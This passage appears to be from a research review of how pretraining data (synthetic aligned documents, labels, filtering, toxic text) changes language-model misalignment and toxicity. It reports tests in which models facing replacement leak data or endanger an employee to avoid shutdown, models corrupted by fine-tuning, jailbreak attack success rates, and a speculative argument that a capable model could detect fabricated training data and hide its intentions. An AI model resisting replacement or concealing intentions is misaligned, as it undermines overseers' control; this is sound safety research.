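Tice and colleagues also tested whether the questions measure misalignment. GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Models that the team had deliberately corrupted by fine-tuning on harmful advice also scored as more misaligned. These checks make it likely that the questions measure obvious misalignment, but they don't show that the documents change behavior outside the test.

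Other evidence suggests the effect is fairly narrow. The aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a questionnaire of about 8,000 personality items, but barely changed its scores for the Big Five traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. OpenAI's replication found no difference on agent tasks.

### A tenth of the text, added late

The short final stage used batches of about 4.2 million tokens, so it made only about 240 parameter updates. With aligned documents, it lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 1%. The full 5.5 billion tokens, spread over about 130,000 updates, lowered it to 9%. The extra stage can't have caused the drop to 1% by itself, because the same stage with misaligned documents raised the rate to 74%.

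This does not mean that a late token has ten times the effect of an early one, because other conditions in the final stage may have contributed. Half of every batch was synthetic, no ordinary training followed that could dilute the effect, and the size of the parameter adjustments rose again to its midtraining peak before falling to zero. Still, late training has the practical advantage that a developer can apply it to a finished base model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on documents about compassion.

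Tice and colleagues see some evidence that much less data than even the smaller dose would be enough. They measured the rates every 2,000 steps during midtraining, and most models came close to their final rates early in the stage. At a 1% share, the first of these checkpoints comes after about 84 million synthetic tokens. However, midtraining also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test format, so some of the early change may come from learning how to answer such questions.

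The full dose was only 1% of all tokens but about a tenth of the pretraining text on AI (5 billion of 51.5 billion tokens), assuming everything the blocklist flagged was about AI. The team designed the blocklist to miss as little as possible, and it caught all 230 hand-labeled documents about misaligned AI or hostile non-human minds. But it also flagged unrelated text, such as a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course, so the real share is higher. If half the flagged tokens were about AI, the synthetic documents would make up about 18% of the pretraining text on AI.

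Combining filtering with aligned documents tests whether the aligned documents' share of the text about AI matters. The filter removed nearly all natural text about AI, raising that share from roughly a tenth to almost all. The misalignment rate fell by only 5 points, from 9% to 4%, whereas the same filter lowered it by 14 points when there were no aligned documents.

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 4%, which is a small drop in percentage points but more than half of the misaligned choices that remained. But the filtered model did slightly worse in the final-stage variant, and after post-training the filter sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The aligned documents apparently didn't need to outnumber the rest of the text about AI, though the test may also have been too easy to show any further improvement.

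### After post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training: 2.15 million example conversations, used twice, and then about 260,000 preference pairs. After this, the untreated model's misalignment rate fell from 45% to 35%, while the rate of the model trained on aligned documents throughout rose from 9% to 13%, shrinking its advantage from 36 points to 22. The team attributes the rise to the subject matter of the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mainly with toxic content and requests for dangerous help, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI.

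Aligned documents added late in training lost more of their effect after post-training. The model with aligned documents in the final stage went from 1% to 15%, and the one with them only in midtraining went from 6% to 24%. The ranking of the base models was therefore a poor guide to the ranking of the assistants. The post-trained model that had seen ten times as much aligned text, spread throughout training, did two points better than the one that had seen it in the short final stage, and no better when both were given the system prompt.

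Such small gaps are hard to interpret because the team trained only one model per condition. They say that cost ruled out repeated runs, and they cite research that found language-model training fairly stable across random seeds. Averaging over eight layouts of the questions accounts for a model's sensitivity to layout but not for differences between training runs.

The main result doesn't depend on such small differences. All six base models with aligned documents scored between 1% and 9%, and all five without them scored 31% or more. But the order of the six may be partly chance. So may the strange result that adding misaligned documents throughout training left the assistant *less* misaligned than the untreated one, at 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior could make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

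The untreated assistant is also a weak baseline. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, ordinary open models of about the same size, scored 17% and 15% on the same questions without a system prompt. With the system prompt, OLMo 2 scored 8%, slightly better than the 9% of the model with aligned documents throughout. The OLMo models were trained more extensively, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a well-trained assistant would have less to gain on this test than the fall from 35% to 13% implies.

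Two further tests measured how durable the effect was. When the team continued training the assistants on more than 700 million tokens of harmless coding and multiple-choice data, misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels. However, fine-tuning on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained with aligned documents.

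The models lost some general ability when trained on the documents. Across seven benchmarks, the average score fell from 49% for the untreated assistant to 45% with aligned documents throughout, and to 47% with either late dose. Most of the larger drop came from easy science questions, where the score fell from 85% to 74%, and everyday physical reasoning, where it fell from 66% to 55%.

The content of the documents probably didn't cause these drops. The physical-reasoning score also fell, to 54%, with misaligned documents throughout training. Aligned documents on the filtered corpus left it at 66%, but the mathematics score fell from 35% to 24%. Because different benchmarks dropped in different runs, the drops look more like variation between training runs. The paper describes scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, as largely unchanged, yet they fell from 53% to 47% with both late doses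 on the unfiltered corpus. It seems plausible that adding documents lowers scores by about two points on average, but one run per condition isn't enough to establish this.

### Doses in between

Tice and colleagues compared only two amounts of data, so they leave the relation between quantity and effect to future work. Baines and colleagues' experiment, set in a fictional shipping office, comes closest to measuring that relation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model picked the charter's crew over the cheapest one when the two differed. The models had practiced only on examples where the two agreed. The figures in parentheses are for control models, which trained on ordinary text instead of documents about the charter.

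| Tokens about the charter | 12 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters | 110 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18 (21) | | |
| 5 million | 39 (29) | 48 (40) | |
| 19–20 million | 49 (18) | 46 (32) | 84 (53) |
| 50 million | 65 (22) | 62 (26) | |
| 190 million | | 75 (43) | 90 (37) |
| 1 billion | | | 89 (no control) |

In the 12-billion-parameter model, a million tokens had no effect, but the gap over the control then widened with every dose, reaching 43 points at 50 million. The effect in the largest model had leveled off by 190 million tokens, and five times as much text made no further difference. A 4-billion-parameter model, not in the table, showed no effect even at 50 million tokens. Larger models may therefore need a smaller dose.

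These figures are noisy. Results for the control models, which saw no text about the charter, ranged from 18% to 29% at one size and from 26% to 43% at another. Differences of about ten points, including the apparent effect of 5 million tokens, could easily be chance. The 20-million-token result for the largest model also came from a slightly different training recipe. A curve fitted to these results would be unreliable because there are so few points and they vary so much.

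The doses in the table count each document four times because training made four passes over the documents. The 190-million-token dose comes from 47.5 million tokens, or about 47,600 documents, and the 5-million-token dose comes from about 1,250 documents. Every dose made up half of its training stage, so the doses would all be identical if measured by share.

Baines and colleagues also used synthetic documents to teach models an invented version of Python, then measured how often the models solved coding problems in it. A 12-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 22 million tokens, and the 110-billion-parameter model after about 40 million. This test measures ability more than disposition, and its results leveled off at a dose where the charter documents' effect on the smaller models was still growing.

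Model spec midtraining, a method from Li and colleagues, would be a natural setting for further experiments that vary the amount of data. It first trains the model on documents about a developer's specification, which are meant to determine what the model learns from the ambiguous example conversations that follow.

In a toy demonstration, two models received identical fine-tuning on examples that expressed only preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, the first model had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred affordable options in fields such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

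The safety test put a model in charge of a company's email, where it found out that it might be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Documents and fine-tuning together cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

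Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples but kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens, and they report no experiment with a different amount of document data. With the documents, the first model needed about 40 times fewer fine-tuning examples to match the results of fine-tuning alone. In the second model, fine-tuning with written reasoning matched the results with the documents once there were enough examples, although both approaches were by then near zero on this test.

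When Baines and colleagues repeated the safety test on the first model with their own training runs, they got 6% with the documents and 44% without, close to the original figures. The cheese demonstration held up less well. They asked whether the documents had a larger effect when fine-tuning followed than when it didn't. In symbols, with T for the strength of the trait, D for the documents and F for the fine-tuning, they calculated:

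[T(D and F) − T(F only)] − [T(D only) − T(neither)]

A positive value means that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples, beyond any direct effect of reading them. Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve values were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three of the models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese examples, so simply reading the documents evidently accounts for part of the effect.

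### Same tokens, different content

On the misalignment questions, the short documents substantially outperformed two collections of stories about admirable AIs, even at a similar share of the tokens. Tice and colleagues used both collections in midtraining. One had 5,219 classic stories rewritten to include a good AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained a steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name.

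The rewritten classics contained more tokens than the short documents, 881 million compared with about 500 million. But each classic was about 170,000 tokens long, so there were roughly 130 short documents for every classic. Most of a novel's tokens go to plot, scenery and other characters. If the useful unit is an AI's decision and the reasons for it, the classics probably contained far fewer of these than the short documents did.

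The team suggests this explanation and two others. A model of this size may be unable to generalize from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes choices. The short documents also resemble the test more closely, which the team concedes "may be the primary driver" of the difference. When told that it was the being with the invented name, the model did have a lower misalignment rate than the untreated model. This is weak evidence that the stories helped, because all these models had trained on the filtered corpus, and filtering alone lowers the rate.

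The shipping-office experiments are a cleaner comparison because the subject and the number of tokens stayed the same. About half of the usual charter documents work through a particular case and choose a crew. Baines and colleagues replaced these with documents that only describe the charter and its purpose. At 50 million tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 37% of conflicts, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% for the control. Removing the worked cases reduced the effect about as much as cutting the usual dose to a tenth, though each figure comes from a single run.

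Explanations in the training text affect a model's behavior, as examples do. Li and colleagues compared three specifications based on the same five rules, using equal amounts of training text for each. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify a harmful action. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the reasons.

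This implies that when a developer selects natural documents by score, the rubric matters as much as the share of training data they make up. Scoring documents for the general pleasantness of their AI characters would rank the rewritten classics highly. The developer would find documents much closer to the short ones that worked by scoring for whether an AI faces a real temptation and explains its refusal.

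### Could the documents backfire?

All of these models are weaker than the best current ones, and one objection applies only to capable models. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a self-described speculative essay, argues that a sufficiently capable model could notice that synthetic documents are fabricated, because they describe events that no other document mentions. The model might conclude that its developers had tried to give it a false picture of the world because they did not trust it. It might then adopt a role familiar from fiction, the sheltered child who discovers the deception and rebels. A model in this role might hide its intentions, which is the kind of behavior the documents were meant to prevent.

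The argument depends on models treating fabricated documents differently from real ones. The essay's author cites an experiment in which models learned to judge the reliability of documents and gave less weight to unreliable ones. A commenter on the essay cites later work by Slocum and colleagues, who found that a source's stated reliability had little effect on how well synthetic documents implanted a belief. The author answers that this work used about 20 million tokens, hundreds of times fewer than the 11 billion that Tice and colleagues generated, and that implanted beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic world knowledge.

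Other replies question the later steps. During pretraining a model probably has no settled view of its own situation, so it would have to remember the documents in detail much later and resent them then. By that time it would have trained on many kinds of synthetic text and would have no obvious reason to single out the documents about good conduct. One commenter thinks a model with no initial leaning toward good behavior would be more likely to resent later training. Several participants favor telling the model during training what the documents are for, which would remove the deception the argument depends on.

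The author agrees that the evidence is weak. The experiments with small models don't provide strong evidence for or against the objection, because the mechanism requires a model that can recognize its own training data and reason about why it is there. Still, the objection gives developers a reason to prefer real documents where enough exist. One commenter notes that early proposals for this kind of training relied mainly on real text, but suspects that there may be too little of it. In that case, developers would again have to repeat a small collection many times.

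## Labelling documents by score instead of removing them

Removing a low-scoring document also removes anything else the model could have learned from it. If the developer labels the document instead, the model still learns its facts and vocabulary, and the developer uses the label to keep the model from imitating the text. Researchers have tried this with scores for toxicity, safety, personal data and code style, all of them substitutes for value scores.

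### How a label steers a model

The developer divides the scores into classes, often just good and bad, and picks a marker for each. A marker can be a new token or an ordinary phrase such as "This is a non-toxic post". The developer puts each marker in front of the text it describes and trains the model with the usual loss. Because good and bad text differ, the marker helps predict what follows, so the model learns to use it like any other context. To get good text, the developer starts the prompt with the good marker. The developer can also mark only the bad text, then steer generation away from continuations after which the model gives the marker a high probability.

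By Bayes' rule, a model that had learned the labels perfectly would write a text x after the good marker with this probability:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

Here p(x) is the probability of x in the whole corpus. The marker raises the probability of texts that would probably have earned the good label and lowers that of the rest. A developer could weaken or exaggerate the effect with an exponent w:

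p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)^w

With w = 0 the label has no influence, and with w = 1 the model uses it as it did in training. A larger w favors texts that are most likely to count as good, according to the model.

The developer therefore chooses what share of the text to label before training, and can then change the label's strength each time the model generates text. The label achieves little if nobody uses it during generation, even when half the corpus carries it. It also can't help, at any strength, if the model saw too few labeled documents to learn what it means. The main experiments vary the share of labeled text but mostly test only two strengths, with the label and without it.

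### Conditional training compared with filtering

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this method, which they called conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Their models were very small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They used three scores: a classifier's estimate of toxicity, the amount of personal information such as email addresses, and the number of violations of a Python style guide. They marked each sentence or line of code separately, which worked substantially better than marking whole documents.

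The average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. The same classifier labeled the training data and scored the output, which may exaggerate this thirteenfold drop.

Filtering ranked second on toxicity and personal data and first on code style. But on personal data and code style it reduced general ability more than any other method, judged by how closely the model's predictions matched those of GPT-3. The loss was small in the toxicity runs. After fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, the ordinary model averaged 72.1, the model trained on labelled documents 71.4 and the model trained on filtered documents 71.0.

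The labels were stricter than the filter. According to a blog post about the paper, also called *pretraining language models with human preferences*, only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good marker. The filter kept the best 25% of documents, and the model was trained on them four times. An equally strict filter would have required about twenty passes over the remaining text. Labels allow a strict standard without this repetition, which may explain part of their advantage.

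Korbak and colleagues also tried multiplying each sentence's loss by a weight based on its score, a smooth version of upsampling. This reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the model considerably less capable. The reduction was probably small partly because the weights were mild. In the toxicity runs the weight was e^(−toxicity), so a sentence certain to be toxic still counted 37% as much as a harmless one.

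None of the methods made the models safe against hostile prompts. Another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would draw out toxic text. The model trained on labelled documents did up to ten times better than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was still rising when the search ended.

### Labels throughout training or only at the end

To compare the effects of different amounts of labelled data, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of training and labelled only the remaining data, about 1.66 billion or 330 million tokens. All the models saw the same text in the same order.

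With labels throughout, toxicity fell to 0.0011. The paper plots the toxicity of the two late runs without stating their final scores, but both were clearly worse, especially the shorter one. The scores for personal data were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with 1.66 billion labeled tokens, and 0.0023 with 330 million (printed as 3.3 billion, evidently a slip). Using five times as many labeled tokens lowered the score by about a fifth, and doubling that amount lowered it by more than a quarter, so the effect did not level off over this range.

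The late runs, however, differed in other ways besides dose. They introduced markers that the model had never seen, which set back its behavior and abilities for about the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run. They also restarted the learning rate schedule. The team suggests that learning good behavior from the start is easier than forgetting bad behavior later, but acknowledges that it lacks strong evidence for this. In the base models of Tice and colleagues, late documents had a larger effect than early ones, though the short final stage also contained a far higher concentration of them.

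In the fully labeled run, toxicity kept falling throughout training with no clear plateau. The graph's axes are logarithmic, so its straight line means that each doubling of the training data lowered the toxicity score by the same proportion, and therefore by a smaller absolute amount each time.

### How much of the corpus needs a label

Korbak and colleagues labeled 99% of sentences and left a random 1% unmarked, which slightly improved general ability. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) labeled much less and varied the amount. It divided its corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API, the tool Longpre and colleagues used for filtering. About 4% of samples scored at least 0.5 and counted as toxic, and about 35% scored below 0.1 and counted as non-toxic. The samples in between were never labeled.

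The team compared a numeric label ("toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5") with a plain-language statement or instruction. In every run they labeled 90% of the toxic samples, or 3.7% of the corpus. For the plain-language labels, they also labeled 11%, 50% or 90% of the non-toxic samples, which came to 3.8%, 17.3% or 31.1% of the corpus.

The table shows the percentage by which each treatment reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, relative to an ordinary model. The main figures are for prompts that began with the non-toxic label, and the figures in parentheses are for the same models prompted without it. The filter replaced all toxic samples with non-toxic ones.

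| Parameters and training tokens | 3.8% labeled non-toxic | 17.3% | 31.1% | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million, 192 billion | 37 (12) | 55 (12) | 59 (7) | 19 |
| 357 million, 300 billion | 27 (4) | 48 (7) | 60 (5) | 16 |
| 1.3 billion, 192 billion | 60 (13) | 61 (14) | 63 (10) | 19 |
| 1.3 billion, 300 billion | 51 (11) | 58 (8) | 64 (9) | 17 |

With the label in the prompt, the effect levels off as the dose grows. Averaged over the four rows, the smallest dose reduced toxicity by 44%, the middle one by 56% and the largest by 61%. The smallest dose gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on less data nearly the full reduction, while the smaller models improved further at the middle dose. The smallest dose was 3.8%, so the effect could rise steeply, or begin at a threshold, anywhere below that.

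This is roughly what theory predicts. The labeled samples are drawn at random from the non-toxic ones, so an ideal model would write the same text after the label no matter how many samples had it. The share of labeled samples matters only because a real model needs enough examples to learn what the label means, and a larger model may need fewer.

The number of labeled samples explains these results less well than it did those for Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase. At a share of 3.8%, the longer runs contained over 50% more labeled samples than the shorter ones, yet the labels worked less well. This may be chance, since the paper gives only one figure per setting, but the results don't suggest that a fixed number of labels is enough.

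With numerical labels, toxicity fell more steadily as the share of labelled data rose. In the smallest model, trained on 192 billion tokens, it fell by 44%, 50% and 60% at the same three shares. Prabhumoye and colleagues still call the middle share optimal, because they judge by an average over eleven tasks and the model with the most labels was worse at detecting biased text. Using many distinct labels worked less well. When they replaced the two fixed numbers with each sample's exact score, to two decimals, toxicity fell by only 7%, probably because the model saw too few examples of each label. They give 36% for the two-number version in this comparison, which doesn't match the 50% in their detailed results, but both figures are far above 7%.

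### What each part of Safety Pretraining added

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters using both a label and three kinds of synthetic text. They handled each document according to its safety score, which ran from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the harm in context. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens, in twelve formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.

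The team turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. It then rewrote the dialogues as articles that teach the same moral lesson, so that it would also appear in the training data outside conversations.

The table gives the attack success rate after safety-oriented instruction tuning followed by fine-tuning on mathematics. Each row from the third down adds something to the row above it.

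| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tag added | 8.4% |

The paper describes moral education as bringing the largest gain, but in its own figures moral education lowered the rate by 5 points, compared with more than 8 for the refusals, 10 for the rewritten documents and nearly 12 for the tag. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the team added the parts, since an early addition has more misbehavior left to remove. The table also doesn't show how the amount of data matters, such as what half or twice as many refusals would have done, because each row changes the kind of data.

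Average scores on nine standard benchmarks barely changed, from 42.8% with unfiltered text to 42.9% with all three kinds of synthetic text, although grade-school mathematics fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The team found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. Sam and colleagues later used the same data for their study of timing.

Because the warning tag appears only in unsafe text, the model learns to predict it when a passage turns harmful. Safe Beam Search uses these predictions during generation. It keeps several partial answers, extends each by one token in several ways, and checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next. It discards the candidates with the highest tag probability and keeps the most fluent of the rest. The fraction discarded, which Maini and colleagues fixed at 50%, determines how strongly the label affects the output.

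The paper varied how densely the tag appeared within unsafe text, with tags amounting to 3%, 5% or 10% of the passage's length. The attack success rate was lowest at 5%. This suggests that adding more tags helps up to a point and then becomes less effective, but the paper names only the best setting and gives no rates, so the differences may be small. The share of documents with a tag stayed the same, so the test does not show how many documents need one.

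Tag density may matter little, because Safe Beam Search uses the probability of a tag only to rank candidates. If tags fill a fraction d of unsafe text, a well-trained model predicts a tag next with a probability of about d times the probability that the passage is unsafe. Multiplying every candidate's value by the same d doesn't change the ranking. Density should matter only through its effect on learning, since sparse tags give the model few examples and dense tags keep interrupting the text it learns from.

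### When nobody uses the label

In Prabhumoye and colleagues' experiments, labelling lost most of its benefit when the prompt had no label. A model with 8.3 billion parameters produced toxic continuations 70% less often than an ordinary model when the prompt included the label, but only 13% less often when it didn't. Filtering reduced them by 20% and didn't require users to add a label. Stricter filters worked better. In the smallest model, replacing 8% of the samples instead of 4% reduced toxicity by 31%.

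Labeling had some benefit even for someone who never used the label, because the researchers had labeled nearly all the toxic text. At the largest dose, only about 0.6% of the unlabeled samples were toxic, compared with 4% of the whole corpus. If the model had kept labeled and unlabeled text completely separate, labeling should have worked about as well as filtering for such a user. It worked less well, so the toxic samples probably still influenced the model's unlabeled writing. Korbak and colleagues' design lacks this protection because the random 1% of text they left unlabeled was as toxic as the rest of their corpus.

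A company that runs its own model can add the good marker to every prompt without users seeing it. Once it releases the weights, anyone can leave the marker out or use the bad marker instead. Korbak and colleagues found that their models tended to write toxic text after the bad marker, even though that marker was on about 95% of sentences, most of them presumably harmless. A commenter on the *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* post proposed deleting the bad marker from the model before release, and the team liked the idea. Deletion works only if the marker is its own token, so it wouldn't work for Prabhumoye and colleagues' most effective labels, which were written in ordinary English that anyone can type.

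Later training can also weaken a label, because most of the conversations used to turn a base model into an assistant contain no labels. Maini and colleagues guarded against this by including some labelled examples in instruction tuning. They then trained the model on mathematics problems, which contained nothing harmful to label, and attack success still stayed near 8%. When they introduced the label only during instruction tuning, the rate after the same mathematics training was about 30%. A label learned in pretraining can evidently survive one round of training without it, but none of the three teams tested whether it also survives preference training or reinforcement learning.

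## How later training changes the curve

A dose curve measured on base models carries over to assistants only if post-training changes every model by the same amount. Let B(d) be the base model's rate of some unwanted behavior at dose d, and C(d) the reduction that later training brings about. The assistant's rate is then:

A(d) = B(d) − C(d)

If C is the same at every dose, the whole curve moves down and keeps its shape. If C grows with the dose, it can cancel or even reverse a rise in B. Tice and colleagues saw a hint of this, though with only one dose and one run. Spreading documents about misaligned AI throughout training made their base model slightly worse, but the finished assistant was better than the untreated one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from tests of six doses of toxic text.

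### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Kenneth Li's team, a different team from the one behind model spec midtraining, trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They started with about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, raising the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. The largest corpus had 25.7 billion tokens. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so a loss of clean data can't explain any change in behavior. They trained two models for each 4chan share, with different random seeds.

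To measure toxicity, they took 3,000 prompts each from Toxigen, which contains benign and hateful statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, which contains sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. Perspective API then rated the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. With 10% 4chan data, the base model's score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on Toxigen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Base toxicity kept rising up to 20% 4chan data, consistent with the filtering experiments of Longpre and colleagues.

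The team then steered the models with inference-time intervention, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates text, but not its parameters. The change applies to attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text. The team chose 30 heads that respond differently to toxic and harmless text and pushed their activity in the non-toxic direction at one of three strengths.

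With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data grew to 10%, then rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Under weak steering, the clean model scored 36.3 on Toxigen and the model with 10% 4chan data scored 16.3.

Few developers build assistants by steering, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more. The table shows toxicity scores after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, both on general-purpose data.

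| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning, Toxigen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | Preference training, Toxigen | Preference training, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After fine-tuning, the curve is almost flat, whereas the base models' scores had risen by 8 and 15 points between the 0% and 10% doses. After preference training, the curve drops steeply and then turns up. Compared with the base models, toxicity on Toxigen after preference training was 6% lower for the clean model and 45% lower for the model with 10% 4chan data. On RealToxicityPrompts, it was 5% and 72% lower.

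The 10% minimum is approximate. On Toxigen, the lowest scores in the table are at 15%, by less than a point, so anything between 10% and 15% would have worked about equally well. The team advises practitioners to find their own number by experiment. Ordinary web text also contains more abuse than the cleaned C4 corpus, so a developer who uses it starts with a higher share of abusive text before adding any.

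Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the loss of the model trained on 4chan from 2.62 to 3.23, but the clean model's only from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare settings that leave the two models with similar losses, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (a loss of 2.85) and strong steering of the clean one. At those settings, the 4chan data helped on Toxigen, where the 4chan model scored 8.2 and the clean model 19.8 (lower is better), but not on RealToxicityPrompts, where they scored 14.3 and 13.3. The preference-trained models are easier to compare, because their losses at the 0% and 10% doses differ by only 0.02.

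The team also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated hostile prompts. Without steering, about four in five attacks succeeded on both the clean model and the one trained on 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, this difference could be due to chance.

### Entangled concepts

Kenneth Li and colleagues think a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which lets later training change it without disturbing much else. Neural networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in the space of their internal activity. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so a push along one also moves the model along others. The team defines the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

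E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a unit vector. An entanglement of 0 means a concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. With N directions in M dimensions, the most entangled concept has an entanglement of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, the team trained a toy model with a four-dimensional internal space. Its training data came from three artificial sources that used the same four symbols but followed different rules for which symbol came next. The model therefore had twelve features to represent in four dimensions, which gave a lower bound of 0.43. The team then made one source rarer than the other two and trained ten models at each level of rarity.

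The rare source's features were more entangled than the other features. As the source's share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward 0.8, the average for the others. If toxicity is similarly rare in a clean corpus, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and adding toxic text would separate them.

This explains the fall in the steered curve but not the rise beyond 10%, since entanglement in the toy model only fell or leveled off. The curve could rise because more examples add little to C once toxicity is distinct enough, while B keeps growing.

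Tests on the Olmo models themselves give the idea some support. The team trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the activity of single attention heads. The classifiers were on average about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the model trained with none. This gain is small, but the number of highly accurate heads, which are the useful ones for steering, also increased. However, the 25% model's steered output was more toxic than the 10% model's, so better recognition can't be the only thing that determines the best dose.

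Toxic language may also be an unusually favorable case, because much of it can be recognized from the words alone. The team leaves open whether dishonesty or other unwanted traits would behave the same way.

### Starting the treatment partway through

Sam and colleagues tested their models after each of several training stages, and the best treatment depended on both the stage and how the model generated text. They used Maini and colleagues' method of rewriting harmful web pages with explanations, refusals, and warning tags. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Each run used only safe documents for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the tokens and a mixture that included the rewritten pages for the rest.

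The table gives the starting points that produced the fewest harmful answers. Under ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most probable, choosing more probable tokens more often. Safe Beam Search discards partial answers that seem likely to lead to a warning tag.

| Stage | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
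| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |

The safe-only base model was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. Safe documents contain few passages that begin like the harmful openings in the test, and few that go on to a refusal or an explanation of the danger. A model trained only on these documents has learned to continue text fluently, so it continues the harmful openings too. The treated mixture, by contrast, contains many examples of a harmful opening followed by a refusal or a warning.

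Sam and colleagues connect the result to the idea that a model must know what harmful content is to avoid it. But the safe-only model saw neither harmful subjects nor refusals in training, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, rewritten pages and refusals each lowered compliance, so both probably matter.

Models that start later also train on less treated text, which makes the effects of timing and dose hard to separate. Because the mixture is the same after every switch, the three later starts use 80%, 40% and none of the treated text in the 0% run. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that more treated text did not consistently make models safer, and conclude that timing matters beyond quantity.

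That conclusion assumes that a larger dose can't do harm. If more treated text helps only up to a point, as it did for the steered models with 4chan text, the 80% or 40% dose could work best even if timing made no difference. An experimenter could separate the effects of dose and timing by giving the late runs a higher concentration of treated text, so that every run receives the same total amount. A run that starts at 60% would need 2.5 times the concentration of the run that starts at 0%.

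The team suggests that a delay helps because a model first needs a general grasp of language and the world, and safety examples that arrive too early might teach only shallow habits. An early start may help Safe Beam Search by giving the model more time to connect the warning tag with harmful text. This second explanation has some support, because simple classifiers separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly in the models that had seen tags from the beginning.

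Models treated from the start of training or from 20% of the way through also complied with slightly more harmless requests under ordinary sampling than models treated later or never. The run treated throughout averaged 37.2% on seven ability tests, while the others averaged between 35.6% and 36.7%.

### Position with the amount held fixed

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) kept the amount of text constant and changed only its order. The experiment started with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. One copy then trained on 500 million tokens of filtered web text followed by 500 million tokens of safety text, and another trained on the same sets in the opposite order. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. Both copies then went through the same fine-tuning, which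 included refusals, and the same preference training.

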